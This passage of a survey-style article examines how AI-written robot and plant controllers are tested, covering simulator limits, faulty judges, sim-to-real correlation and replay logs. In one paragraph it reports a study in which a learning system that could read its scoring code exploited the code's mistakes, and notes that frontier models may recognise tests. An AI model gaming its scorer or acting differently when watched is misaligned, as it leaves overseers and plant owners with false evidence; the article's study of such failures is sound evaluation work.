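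A mistaken check does more damage if the AI also learns from it. Li and colleagues describe an agent that built its own success detector for a simulated robot and calibrated it on 16 attempts. The detector marked 699 later attempts as successful, but 91% of them had failed. Each of these results ended the attempt and went into the agent's memory as fact. The agent's final score was 4.6%, while two other runs with the same setup scored 15.5% and 23.6%.

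One remedy is to finalize the success test before anyone writes the controller. Li and colleagues describe a robot-training system in which one AI role writes and freezes the test, and another then writes the controller. The controller must pass from starting positions not used in its development, and an independent reviewer inspects every recorded attempt. This stops the controller's author from adjusting the test, though the role that writes the test can still introduce a misunderstanding.

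### What PLCWorld leaves out, and what it makes possible

PLCWorld's simulated plant does not model contact forces, bending or deformation. A gripper either holds a workpiece or does not, so the tests cannot include a part slowly slipping out of its fingers. The simulator also keeps device response times within the range stated in the specification the model received, which excludes a worn gripper that takes 0.3 seconds to respond.

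Kim and colleagues verified their software against a second, separately written system for running Structured Text. The two systems produced the same verdicts in all 5,570 cases compared, and four practitioners reviewed the tasks for plausibility. But nobody has validated the simulated plant's responses against measurements from physical equipment. Under the weakest-link rule, that missing comparison limits any claim about real machines.

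Some of the faults would still occur on a real machine. The program that waits for a receipt before releasing the workpiece would get stuck on any machine where X22 has the stated meaning, regardless of friction and wear. Finding the fault in a simulator takes a few seconds of computing, whereas on a production line someone would have to notice that the line had stopped and work out why.

Simulators also allow experiments that would be impractical on real equipment. Repeating thousands of machine cycles from identical starting states would tie up a production line for weeks, if it were possible at all. To test whether the programs were failing only because they were slow, Kim and colleagues doubled the deadlines and reran the same programs on all 8,514 cases from the six models. Only 44 cases changed from failure to success, and 11 changed from success to failure, so a little more time would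 not have fixed most of the failures.

The strongest argument for simulation is that failures hurt nobody. GPT-5.5's programs broke a safety rule in 231 cases. The listed rules cover hazards such as collisions and movement without an interlock, and no plant manager would allow 231 violations on working machinery to test a program. A simulator is often the only place to test what a controller does when the situation is already dangerous. It can also catch more ordinary errors before they reach the machine. Li and colleagues describe a system that runs AI-written programs for ABB robots in the manufacturer's simulator, where it has found unreachable targets and a suction gripper that released at the wrong height, both of which checks of the code alone had missed.

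### When the judge is wrong

All these results depend on a judge, meaning whatever decides whether an attempt succeeded. PLCWorld's judge is code that reads the state of the simulated plant. Kim and colleagues tested it with 542 deliberately faulty programs, each breaking a particular rule, and the judge caught every one under at least one condition. It also accepted 72 correct programs that solved tasks differently from the reference solutions. Few benchmarks report the error rate of their judges.

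Audits of robot simulators in 2026 show what can go wrong without such tests. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026) reports that the judges in the RoboTwin 2.0 benchmark check the gripper's commanded position instead of the actual position of its fingers. This is like accepting a new chilled-water setpoint as proof that the water has warmed. The audit found that judging errors inflated scores in one benchmark, lowered them in another and did both in RoboTwin. *Faster and Better?* (2026) lists 22 bugs in robot benchmarks. In one task, the robot was supposed to move drinkware from one counter to another, but both were the same counter, so the task counted as complete before the robot had moved. Li and colleagues report that after the auditors' repairs, one system's score on a group of tasks rose from 0.4% to 53.2%, moving it from last place to first.

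A judge can also work as written and still contradict the instruction. In *OpenRUA*, Chu, Barr and colleagues (2026) gave a general-purpose coding agent access to the standard software of simulated robots and let it write its own control programs. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, the agent succeeded in 99% of attempts on one benchmark and 87% on another. They then studied 413 failures, including those on a third, harder benchmark. In 79 of them, the agent had met its own reasonable reading of the task but missed a condition that the instruction did not state. For example, it pulled a drawer open by up to 136 mm when the judge required more than 140 mm. In another 19, the judge contradicted the instruction. One task told the robot to put the left moka pot on the stove, and the agent placed it 1.2 mm from the centre of the burner, but the judge was checking the other pot. Another task required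 a 100 mm mug to fit into a 55 mm slot.

These errors counted against the agent, so its true performance may have been better than its score. But Chu and colleagues examined only the failures, so they would have missed any attempts wrongly scored as successes, which is the more dangerous error on a working plant. Their simulator also stops its clock while the model computes, which removes the delay that a real arm would have.

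Even a scoring program without bugs may not measure the skill a benchmark is meant to test. In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a very small model with no component for reading language. It scored at or near the best published results on LIBERO, a popular benchmark of tasks given as written instructions. A high score on LIBERO is therefore poor evidence that a robot can follow instructions.

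When code cannot read the state of the scene, developers increasingly use an AI model to judge from a recording whether the robot succeeded. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 such judges on 2,197 robot attempts from 14 public collections, 12 of which were recorded on real robots. It scored them by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a judge identifies correctly. Guessing scores 0.50. The best judge scored 0.77, and none scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks where success depends on whether two parts are properly in contact.

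A judge with a score of 0.77 can greatly distort a test result. If the judge is right 77% of the time on both successes and failures, a controller that never succeeds would get a measured success rate of 23%. Two controllers with true success rates of 60% and 80% would get measured rates of about 55% and 66%, so roughly half of the difference between them would disappear.

Balanced accuracy matters because a useless judge can score well on plain accuracy. RoboFAC-7B is a model trained to detect robot failures. Its developers reported an accuracy of 80.6% on a test set in which about 80% of the attempts were failures, so labelling every attempt a failure would have scored about 80%. On FailBench's evenly split sample, it labelled all 30 failures and 28 of the 30 successes as failures, for a balanced accuracy of 0.53.

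When RoboFAC-7B errs, it tends to report failure, but other judges tend to report success. Navasardyan and colleagues read some of one model's reasoning and found that it tended to call an attempt a success when the evidence was unclear, though they describe this inspection as informal. Li and colleagues cite firmer evidence on another AI judge, which accepted 61 of 101 failed attempts. False successes are worse for a plant owner because they may let a bad program reach the machine, whereas a false alarm wastes some time.

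An AI that can read the code that scores it may also learn to satisfy that code instead of the instruction. In one study that Li and colleagues summarise, two versions of a learning system practised on simulated robot tasks. One version could read the scoring code, and the other was told only whether each attempt had passed. On 16 tasks where the code disagreed with the instruction, the first version later scored 51.6% and the second 27.8%. When the researchers rescored the same attempts with criteria that followed the instructions, the first version scored 45.0% and the second 47.2%. The first version's whole lead had come from learning the scoring code's mistakes. Hiding the code does not fully solve the problem, because frontier models often consider that they may be under test, so their behaviour in a simulator is weaker evidence of how they will behave in service.

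### Simulation as a gate before hardware

In the tests so far, a wrong verdict produces a wrong score. Some systems instead use a simulator's verdict to decide whether a command reaches the machine. Li and colleagues describe a system for trapped-ion physics experiments in which a command runs only if it carries a digital token tied to its exact contents. The system issues the token after the command has run safely in a simulator or an operator has approved it. The token prevents a serious failure in which one version of a program passes the test and a different version runs.

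Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems*, a separate group from the survey's, propose a more elaborate gate for machines that print or coat long strips of flexible material. The strip, called the web, runs from one roll to another over motor-driven rollers. If its tension varies too much, it can wrinkle or suffer damage. In the framework, language-model agents build a simulation of the line, choose a controller and tune it. After the controller goes into service, an agent studies its errors and proposes new settings. Each proposal has to meet three criteria in the simulation before it reaches the line:

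- every motor command, and the speed at which it changes, stays within set limits;
- a combined measure of tracking error, overshoot and settling time is lower than with the current settings;
- the web stays close enough to its targets even if the model's parameters are somewhat wrong.

The third criterion is the only one that allows for errors in the model. With θ for the model's parameters, such as friction and roller size, y for the simulated tensions and speeds, and y_ref for their targets, it requires

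max ‖y(t; θ + Δθ) − y_ref(t)‖ < δ, over all parameter errors Δθ no larger than ε.

In the published test, two approved changes reduced the average tension error from 2.36 to 1.04 newtons. In a second scenario, where the line sped up tenfold, three changes reduced it from 1.67 to 0.29 newtons. A conventional predictive controller had average errors of 1.62 newtons in the first scenario and 1.01 in the second. The "real" line in these tests was a second simulation, although the abstract refers to validation on a "lab-scale R2R system". The researchers leave tests on hardware to future work.

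The gate's model was deliberately inaccurate. For example, its friction value was 10, while the simulated line's was 15, and its random disturbances were a fifth as strong as the line's. The controller the agents first chose had an error of 0.38 newtons in the tuning model but started at 2.36 newtons on the simulated line. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover when the model contains wrong numbers.

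Both simulations use the same equations, so the test does not show that the method can recover from wrong ones. The equations assume, among other things, that the web never slips on the rollers. Suppose a real web slips when the tension changes quickly, and an agent proposes more aggressive settings. In simulation, the motor commands stay within limits, tracking improves, and the result holds for every friction value and roller size in the permitted range. The change would meet all three criteria because no choice of parameters makes the simulated web slip. The framework can re-estimate its parameters from operating data during downtime, but that would give a better friction value in a model where the web still cannot slip.

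Using the same model for tuning and approval makes this worse, because settings that score well only because of an error in the model will pass the gate because of the same error. The gate can also block settings that would help the real line, since they fail the second criterion if the model wrongly predicts that they will do worse.

The gate is still worth having because language models do make proposals that exceed the motor limits or make the simulated line unstable, and it will stop them. It would be more useful if different people built the approving model and used different simplifications from those in the tuning model. Engineers would then know where to look when a proposal passed in one model and failed in the other. But the two models could still share an assumption, and only measurements on a real line can establish whether the web slips.

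## Experiments that compare the simulator with the real machine

Researchers measure a simulator's accuracy by running the same controller in the simulator and on the real machine, from matching starting conditions, and comparing the results. The difference is called the sim-to-real gap. Most recent experiments of this kind use robot arms, because an arm can repeat a task dozens of times in a day from nearly the same position, while a cooling plant has only one summer a year in which to test hot-weather operation.

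### Where the gap comes from

Contact is hard to simulate because the forces between two touching surfaces depend on details too small to measure, such as roughness, moisture and dust. Simulators replace those details with a few numbers, such as a friction coefficient. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) lists inaccurate contact physics and friction values among the causes of the gap between simulation and reality, along with differences in lighting and surface texture. Soft objects are even harder to simulate. In *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions*, Zhang, Sha and colleagues (2025) had a robot thread a rope through a clip. When they gave the simulated rope one stiffness throughout, instead of values fitted to a video of the real rope, it failed to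 enter the clip. A sticking valve in a process plant is also hard to simulate, because it stays still through small changes in its command and then jumps.

Real controllers also act on old information. A gripper moving at 0.5 metres per second travels 5 cm during a 0.1-second delay, so a controller that reacts to the latest camera image is aiming from a position the gripper has already left. In a slower loop, a late temperature reading makes the controller keep correcting after the error has gone, and the temperature overshoots. Engineers can allow for a constant delay. Jitter, or variation in the delay, is harder to allow for because the age of each measurement is unknown. Many simulators have neither delay nor jitter because they pass each new state to the controller immediately.

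Sensors add noise, and their readings drift. Cameras also differ in how they record colour, which alone can change what a robot does. Zhang and colleagues scanned their workspace with a phone, whose colours differed from those of the robot's cameras. When they did not correct for this, the simulated robot pushed a block differently from the real one.

The gap between the simulator and the real machine grows after the test as the machine wears. Coils clog, belts stretch and the rubber on a gripper's fingers wears smooth, so a simulator that matched the plant in March can be wrong by October even if nobody has changed the software.

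People change the conditions too. Office staff prop doors open and put heaters under their desks, and few simulators include this behaviour. Li and colleagues cite a learned robot controller that succeeded in 13 of 20 real trials. After someone reorganised the laboratory, it failed in all 8 trials from the same starting conditions, so the earlier success rate applied only to the original layout.

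In a closed loop, these errors compound. If the first push turns a block two degrees too far, the next camera image changes, and so does the next command. Badithela and colleagues point out that even repeated real trials from the same starting position can end differently. This makes a single trial very difficult to predict, so paired experiments mostly compare averages.

### Randomising the simulator during training

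Developers can reduce the gap by training the controller on many slightly different simulated machines. In domain randomisation, the training software draws new values for properties such as friction, mass, delay, sensor noise and lighting before each simulated attempt. Write θ for the controller's parameters, ξ for one set of drawn values, and J(θ, ξ) for the controller's score on the machine that ξ describes. Training then looks for the θ that maximises

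E[J(θ, ξ)], the average score with ξ drawn at random from chosen ranges.

For the cooling plant, developers might let the simulated pumps take from 5 to 60 seconds to respond, shift each temperature reading by up to 0.5 °C, and cut the coils' capacity by up to 30%. The controller then can't rely on pumps responding in exactly 10 seconds. If the real plant falls within these ranges, it resembles another of the variations the controller was trained on.

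In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2018), Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues trained controllers in simulation to push a puck to a target with a robot arm, then tested them on a real arm. A controller trained without randomising the simulator's properties failed on the real arm, while one trained with randomisation did about as well there as in simulation. When they stopped randomising one property at a time, performance suffered particularly from fixing the timing of actions or the sensor noise, which suggests that delay and noise matter as much as friction.

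Wider ranges can reduce a controller's performance. In *One Net to Rule Them All* (2025), Ferede, Blaha and colleagues trained controllers for racing drones with the drone's properties varied by 0, 10, 20 or 30%. The controllers trained without randomisation failed to transfer to the real drones. More randomisation made the controllers more robust but slower, because a controller that must suit many drones cannot fly any one of them at its limit. A cooling controller trained on very wide ranges would presumably save less energy for the same reason.

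Randomisation varies only a model's parameter values, so it could not have made the web slip in the roll-to-roll simulation. It also makes the training score harder to interpret, because the score is an average over thousands of simulated machines and does not predict performance on the owner's machine.

### Two measures of agreement

Suppose that researchers test N controllers, and that controller i succeeds at a rate S_i in the simulator and R_i on the real machine. Pearson's correlation coefficient, r, measures how closely the pairs follow a rising or falling straight line. With S̄ and R̄ for the averages,

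r = Σ (S_i − S̄)(R_i − R̄) / √[Σ (S_i − S̄)² × Σ (R_i − R̄)²].

It runs from −1 to 1, and a value of 1 means that the points lie exactly on a rising line.

The second measure, mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), comes from the 2024 paper that introduced SIMPLER, a set of simulated robot tests designed to match real ones. It looks only at mistakes in the ranking, and weighs each by how much it matters on the real machine. For two controllers i and j, let V(i, j) = |R_i − R_j| if the simulator and the real machine disagree about whether i is worse than j, and 0 if they agree. Then

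MMRV = (1/N) Σ_i max_j V(i, j).

MMRV is the average of each controller's worst ranking mistake. An MMRV of zero means the simulator never put two controllers in the wrong order.

Both measures can look excellent when the simulator is badly wrong about performance. Here are three invented controllers:

| Controller | Simulated success | Real success | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 60% | 39 points |
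| B | 95% | 50% | 45 points |
| C | 90% | 30% | 60 points |

The formula gives r = 136.7 / √(40.7 × 466.7), or about 0.99. The order is the same in both columns, so MMRV is 0. A developer who used the simulated figures to pick the best of the three would correctly choose A. A plant owner who requires a success rate of at least 90% would approve all three on those figures, but even A fails four times in ten on the real machine.

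This is because the first formula subtracts the averages before comparing the scores. Adding 40 points to every simulated score, or halving them all, leaves r unchanged. MMRV does not depend on the size of the simulated scores.

Another weakness of MMRV is that a simulator can score fairly well even if every controller fails in it. If the simulator reversed the order of A, B and C, MMRV would be 0.27. If all three failed every time, it would be only 0.13, because a tie counts as a mistake for the worse controller of each pair but not for the better one. Zhang and colleagues found a similar case when they tested IsaacLab, a widely used robot simulator, on the rope task. Its MMRV of 0.270 was better than the 0.343 of their own simulator without colour correction, but its r was worse, at 0.24 against 0.71. They attribute IsaacLab's low MMRV to success rates that were low throughout.

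### What the paired experiments found

The simulators in recent paired studies are built in quite different ways. *DREAM* (Sato, Matsushima and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds a robot's workspace from a short video. Zhang and colleagues start from scans and model soft objects as networks of masses and springs. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (Wang, Syed and colleagues, 2026) uses a neural network, trained on about 600 recorded episodes per task, to predict the next camera image from the robot's action. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) also predicts video. *MolmoSpaces* (Kim, Pumacay and colleagues, 2026) uses conventional physics simulators with more than 230,000 indoor scenes.

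| Simulator | Controllers compared | Real evidence | Pearson's r | Simulated scores against real ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREAM | 3 | 15 trials per controller and task | 0.98 and 0.99 on two tasks | 7 to 14 points too low, with one exact match |
| Interactive World Simulator | 4, at several stages of training | 20 starting positions per task | Strongly positive on all four tasks | Slightly too high on three tasks |
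| Soft-body simulator | 4, at several stages of training | 16 to 27 trials per controller version, depending on the task | 0.90 to 0.94 on three tasks | Similar overall, but well off for some controllers |
| RoboWorld | 8 | Existing leaderboard of real trials | 0.989 | On different scales |
| MolmoSpaces | Several published controllers | 752 existing picking trials | 0.96 on picking | On different scales |

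These are good results with a practical use. A laboratory with twenty versions of a controller can use such a simulator to choose which two to test on the robot. In the soft-body study, one controller for packing a toy performed best after 5,000 rounds of training and much worse after 7,000, and the simulator showed the same rise and fall.

A random ranking of three controllers is correct one time in six, so DREAM's MMRV of 0 on each task is weaker evidence than it looks, even though the two tasks agree. With 15 trials, one extra success changes the success rate by almost 7 points, so DREAM's error of 7 to 14 points equals one or two trials per controller. However, the error was in the same direction in five of the six comparisons.

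RoboWorld's scores correlate with those of RoboArena, a leaderboard of real trials in many laboratories, at r = 0.989. With eight controllers and 4,186 simulated attempts, this is unlikely to be due to chance. But a language model scores each generated video from 0 to 5 for progress on the task, and a correlation between two such scales cannot show how often a controller would fail. When Jeon and colleagues scored plain success instead of progress, the correlation between the two rankings fell from 0.970 to 0.922. The leaderboard also has errors. Li and colleagues cite a statistical analysis that found, with 90% confidence, that its ranking method puts two controllers in the wrong order in one group of four.

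Jeon and colleagues also altered the starting images to look like spacecraft interiors, nuclear facilities and disaster sites, then ran the controllers in the video model from those images. The simulated scores again correlated highly (0.970) with the same leaderboard, but no real robot was tested in any of those places. The simulated ranking hardly changed with the scenery, which could mean that the controllers handle such changes well or that the video model does not reproduce what makes a disaster site difficult.

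MolmoSpaces has a similar limitation, since its real-world results come from earlier trials that other laboratories ran in other rooms, with partial credit for unfinished attempts. The agreement on picking is more impressive because nobody tuned the simulated rooms to match the real ones. There were fewer real trials of opening and closing doors and drawers, and the correlation for those tasks was positive but much less certain. The Interactive World Simulator had an easier test, because its 20 starting positions per task came from the same range as its training recordings. The study therefore doesn't show how the simulator behaves outside that range.

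The last column of the table matters most for predicting performance. DREAM's simulated scores were too low, and Li and colleagues describe a simulator built on Google's Veo video model that also underestimated success. The Interactive World Simulator's scores were mostly too high, but the direction can change within one simulator, and it did not overstate results on its fourth task, pushing a T-shaped block. A blurred image could lower the simulated score by making the controller miss an object it would have found on the real machine, while simplified contact could raise the score by letting the controller keep hold of an object it would have dropped.

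No single correction can therefore work for every simulator. Adding ten points would improve DREAM's predictions and make the Interactive World Simulator's worse. Developers can learn the correction for a given simulator, machine and task only by running paired trials with them, and most do not. Li and colleagues found that most results for AI agents that write robot programs have no paired real trials.

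### What improves the agreement

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (June 2026) compares three simulators with real robots on nine tabletop tasks. It tests five vision-language-action (VLA) models, which are neural networks that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. The models made 11,800 simulated attempts and 1,115 real ones, which varied in the scene's appearance, the layout, the wording of the instruction, and the object to be handled.

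Averaged over these changes, r was 0.79 for the simulator REALM, 0.73 for VLA-Arena and 0.40 for SIMPLER. In 2024, SIMPLER's developers had reported a strong correlation in tests that used other controllers and tasks, so a simulator that predicts real results well for one set of controllers may not do so for the next. The correlation also varied with the type of change: for VLA-Arena, r was 0.99 when the instructions changed and 0.24 when the scene's appearance changed.

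REALM also best matched the real robots' pattern of failures. On those robots, unfamiliar objects reduced performance the most, followed by changes of layout, while changes in wording and appearance had less effect. REALM matched the largest and smallest effects and placed layout between them. In VLA-Arena, layout changes reduced performance by far the most and unfamiliar objects relatively little, so a developer using it would have worked on the wrong weakness. For a cooling plant, the equivalent check would be whether the controller performs poorly on the same kinds of day in the simulator as in the building.

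Even on the real machine, the controllers' ranking depended on the conditions. One controller came first when the appearance changed, and another came first under the other three kinds of change.

The controllers then received a little extra training in REALM before being tested there, so that their scores would reflect their ability at the task rather than their unfamiliarity with the simulator's graphics. The average r rose from 0.785 to 0.878, and MMRV fell from 0.030 to 0.015. Too much extra training had the opposite effect, because the controllers began to repeat fixed movements.

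Zhang and colleagues measured what each part of their simulator contributed by removing it:

| Task | Full simulator | Without colour correction | Without fitted physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packing a soft toy | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Threading a rope | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 0.92 | 0.53 | 0.91 |

The entries are values of r. Fitted physics mattered most for the soft toy and hardly at all for the rigid block, where colour accounted for nearly all the difference. Developers who improve whichever part of the simulator is easiest may gain nothing, and they need real trials to find out which part matters.

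Careful modelling can reduce the error in the scores as well as in the ranking. Li and colleagues cite a study of one two-armed robot cell in which the average error fell from 17.5 points with a standard recipe to 7.0 with a hand-built reconstruction. An error of 7 points is still too large to support a claim that a machine works 99% of the time.

### Combining many simulated trials with a few real ones

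If the correction has to come from paired trials, researchers need to know how few are enough. Badithela and colleagues address this with SureSim, a statistical method that uses a few real trials to measure the simulator's average error and many simulated trials to reduce the effect of chance.

The researchers first draw n + N test situations at random, for example objects and starting positions, and run all of them in the simulator. They pick n of the situations at random and run those on the real robot too. This time, let i count the situations, with S_i for the simulated score and R_i for the real one. The estimate of average real performance is

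(1/(n + N)) Σ S_i over all situations + (1/n) Σ (R_i − S_i) over the paired ones.

The first term is the success rate in simulation. The second, called the rectifier, is the real success rate minus the simulated one, measured in situations that have both kinds of trial. Suppose that the controller succeeds in 72% of 760 simulated trials. In the 60 situations that also have a real trial, it succeeds in 70% of the simulated runs and 50% of the real ones. The estimated real success rate is 72% + (50% − 70%) = 52%.

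SureSim then computes a confidence interval around the estimate, using a method that is valid for small samples and requires only that the scores lie between known limits. The interval is valid even if the simulator is inaccurate and the direction of its error is unknown, though a poor simulator makes the interval wider.

Whether the simulated trials help depends on how well they track the real ones, situation by situation. If σ_R and σ_S are the spreads of the real and simulated scores and ρ is the correlation between them, the variance of the differences is

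σ_R² + σ_S² − 2ρσ_Rσ_S.

With plenty of simulated trials, this variance replaces σ_R², which applies when the estimate uses real trials alone. It is smaller than σ_R² only if the correlation ρ exceeds σ_S / (2σ_R). If the real and simulated scores vary equally, ρ must exceed 0.5 for the simulator to make the estimate more precise.

Badithela and colleagues tested a controller trained to pick up a tomato on a range of other objects, using 60 paired trials and up to 700 additional simulated trials. The correlation between real and simulated results was 0.72. The 90% interval averaged 16 points wide, compared with 18.7 points from the real trials alone, which is equivalent to needing over a quarter fewer real trials. With a second controller and a correlation of 0.59, the reduction was a little over 20%. When the same controller was tested on three easier starting positions, the correlation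 was about −0.05, and adding more than 2,000 simulated trials brought no improvement.

These savings are modest, but they fairly reflect what the simulator contributes. The r of 0.96 or 0.99 in the earlier table compares the averages of whole controllers, which are much easier to match than results in single situations, so reporting a high r can make real trials seem almost unnecessary.

SureSim's guarantee holds only if the situations are independent draws from the range of conditions that the claim covers and the real trials are a random selection from those situations. Badithela and colleagues could only approximate this. They used about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchenware, and took the extra simulated objects from a separate library of 3D models, after removing types with no real counterpart. If the library's objects were easier to pick up, the estimate would be too high, and the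 rectifier would not correct it because it measures error only on the paired objects.

Independent trials are harder to arrange in a process plant or a building. Engineers cannot test humid summer weather in February, and one day's conditions affect the next, as when a building that overheated on Monday starts Tuesday warm. Treating 60 consecutive summer days as 60 independent trials would therefore give a confidence interval that is too narrow. The interval also describes average performance, so it does not usefully limit the rate of a failure that happens once in ten thousand hours.

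### Controllers that went straight from simulator to hardware

Some controllers trained in simulation have worked on difficult machines at the first attempt. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022), Degrave, Felici and colleagues trained a neural network to control the plasma in TCV, an experimental fusion machine in Lausanne. The network read 92 measurements and set the voltages of 19 magnet coils 10,000 times a second. It ran on the real machine with no further training, held the plasma in several shapes, and also held two separate plasmas at once.

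Several things made this possible. The equations that relate coil currents to the plasma's shape are well established. Where the simulator left physics out, such as the details of how heat and current spread through the plasma, the researchers randomised the relevant values over ranges taken from earlier TCV experiments. They also modelled the power supplies' delays and the sensors' noise. They kept the network out of conditions where they knew the simulator was unreliable by penalising it during training for entering them. A conventional controller started each plasma before the network took over, and each experiment lasted a few seconds at most. A follow-up, *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023), improved the accuracy of the plasma's shape by up to 65% in simulation and then tested the new controllers on TCV.

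Drone racing is a second strong case. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (2023), trained a controller called Swift that won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. Before the races, the researchers flew the drone on the real track, measured how its motion and position estimates differed from the simulator's, added those differences to the simulator and retrained the controller. Swift depended on the track looking the way it had during training, and it could not recover from a crash as a human pilot can. In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology beat human champions in a knockout tournament in Abu Dhabi, using a neural network that sent commands directly to the motors.

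Neither flying nor magnetic control involves physical contact, which helps to explain these successes. The forces change smoothly, engineers can measure the actuators' delays beforehand, and the task covers one machine or one track for seconds or minutes. A chiller shares some of these advantages, but it has to run for longer, and people keep changing the building around it.

These cases show that a simulator can produce an excellent controller, but not that the simulator score alone would have been enough to predict this, because the convincing evidence came from real flights and plasma experiments. The researchers could also tolerate a failure, since a lost plasma only ends the experiment and a crashed drone needs new propellers. Failure is harder to tolerate in a working plant, so a controller there needs a supervised trial.

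Recent results with robot arms are more mixed. Sato and colleagues used their reconstructed workspace to generate 1,000 simulated demonstrations of putting a block into a bowl. A controller trained on them succeeded in 93% of real trials, compared with 87% after training on 100 human demonstrations. Each figure comes from 15 trials, so the difference is one success. On a longer task with two pieces of fruit, a smaller controller succeeded in only 7% of trials after training on simulated demonstrations, compared with 27% after training on human ones.

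Wang and colleagues had people operate a robot inside their video simulator and trained controllers on the recordings. One type of controller scored 88% on average, compared with 90% when trained on the same number of real demonstrations. The simulator had learned from about six hours of real robot data per task, so the approach still requires real data, collected at an earlier stage.

Li and colleagues describe a controller trained on 500 simulated demonstrations of changing a lamp's bulb. On the real robot, it grasped the lamp shade in all ten trials and unscrewed the bulb in two. Unscrewing a bulb requires steady contact while the hand turns, and simulators still reproduce such contact poorly.

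## Replay logs and shadow operation

A plant's records can provide evidence about a controller before anyone connects it to the equipment. The most useful record is the replay log, which is complete enough to re-run or reconstruct a decision. Engineers use replay logs to work out why an old controller acted as it did, or to predict how a new one would have behaved on the old inputs. Reconstructing a past decision is easier than predicting a new one, because the event has already happened and the record only has to be complete.

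### What the log must contain

Suppose the air in the office building became too humid after the AI raised the chilled-water setpoint to 9 °C. Engineers investigating the problem need the readings exactly as the AI received them. If the humidity reading was missing and the building's database later filled the gap with an average, the AI will seem to have ignored a reading it never had. The engineers also need to know which clock produced each timestamp. If the AI's server clock runs 40 seconds behind the building controllers' clock, a decision made 10 seconds after a warning will appear in the log 30 seconds before the warning.

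| Record | Use in reconstructing an old decision | Use in predicting a new controller's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Raw inputs, including gaps | Show what the AI had to work with | Become the new controller's inputs |
| Clock source and time stamps | Establish what the AI knew when it acted | Let the replay deliver readings with their real delays |
| Model and software versions, configuration, prompt | Identify what made the decision | Identify the controller that shaped the data |
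| Random seeds, sampling settings, full output | Let engineers repeat the decision, or at least read it | Show how much the old commands varied by chance |
| Command proposed and command sent | Reveal any change by a parser or limit on the way | Show which command the plant responded to |
| Overrides | Separate the operator's actions from the AI's | Mark the periods when someone else was in control |
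| Plant response | Shows what the command did | Supplies the outcomes for any estimate |
| Probability of each possible command | Rarely needed | Needed to reweight old results |

Singh and colleagues ask for most of these records, plus calibration files, scheduler settings and a note of every reset. They warn that evidence decays if nobody keeps the software versions fixed, because simulator defaults, online model services and even the low-level code on graphics processors change.

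### Why a language model may not repeat a decision

A PLC program will produce the same outputs if it starts from the same state and receives the same inputs at the same times, but a language model may not. The model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text and normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. Developers can turn off this randomness by setting a parameter called temperature to 0, which makes the model always take the most probable piece. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that online services can still give different answers to the same prompt at temperature 0.

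The main cause is other users' traffic. A server processes requests in batches, and the batch size depends on how many users are waiting. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), a different batch size changes how the server splits up long sums. Computers round as they add, so the order of addition can change the total. In four-digit arithmetic, adding 0.4 to 1,000 twice gives 1,000, because each step rounds down, but adding the two 0.4s together first gives 1,001. These tiny differences change the output only when two candidates are almost tied, but that can be enough to change an "8" to a "9" in a setpoint.

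Thinking Machines Lab published replacement code that gives the same sums whatever the batch size, and LMSYS built on it in SGLang, its software for running language models. An owner who runs the model in-house can use this to make its decisions repeatable. A customer of an online service usually can't, and the provider may withdraw the model. The log should therefore store the full output, since it may be impossible to regenerate. If the model is still available, re-running it is worthwhile because it shows how typical a decision was. If it chooses 9 °C in 190 of 200 repeats, that decision was typical, and if it does so in only three, the decision was rare.

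### Protecting the record

After an accident, someone may have a reason to change the log. A hash function makes this detectable. It turns a file of any length into a short code, and changing a single digit in the file produces a different code. Log software can chain the entries by including each code in the next calculation:

h_i = H(entry i, h_{i−1}).

If someone alters entry 500, its code and every later code will no longer match. A forger with full access could recompute the rest of the chain, so the owner should regularly send the latest code to an outside party, such as an insurer. Append-only storage adds another barrier because it allows new entries but prevents anyone from changing or deleting old ones. Singh and colleagues recommend both measures, along with separate roles and independent review, against insiders who alter logs or report selectively.

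Hashing protects an entry only after the software computes its hash. A false reading still gets a valid hash, and an unrecorded event leaves nothing to check. Singh and colleagues describe attackers who replay old measurements into a system or shift its clock, so that a digital twin shows a safe state that never occurred. Hashing a log of that false state would preserve it without revealing the deception.

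### A recorded plant does not react

Even with complete, accurate records, replay cannot show how a plant would respond to a new AI system's decisions. Suppose engineers replay last August's measurements to the AI. At 2 p.m. the log shows water at 7 °C and humidity at 60%, and the AI raises the water setpoint to 9 °C. The 2:15 measurement still comes from a building with 7 °C water, because the AI's decision cannot change the recorded data. Replay is therefore an open-loop test of a controller meant to run in a closed loop.

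The AI's mistakes therefore have no consequences in the replay. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) models such consequences for robots that assist people. In the model, each error takes the robot further from the situations in its training data and raises the chance of another error by a fixed amount. If the chance starts at 1% per step and each error adds one percentage point, the robot takes about 518 steps on average to make 99 errors, and from then on it errs at every step. A replay that returns the robot to the recorded path after each step would keep the chance at 1% and count about five errors in 518 steps.

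The log also covers only the settings used under the old controller. If operators never set the water above 8 °C, the log contains no measurement of this plant at 9 °C, however many years it covers. Extrapolating from the log may underestimate humidity at that temperature. If average humidity was 58% at 7 °C and 60% at 8 °C, a straight line gives 62% at 9 °C, but humidity may rise much faster if the coil valves are fully open by 8.5 °C, because they can't open further to compensate for warmer water. An engineer can't tell from the log whether this would happen, and needs a validated model of the coils to predict it.

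### Estimating results from old data

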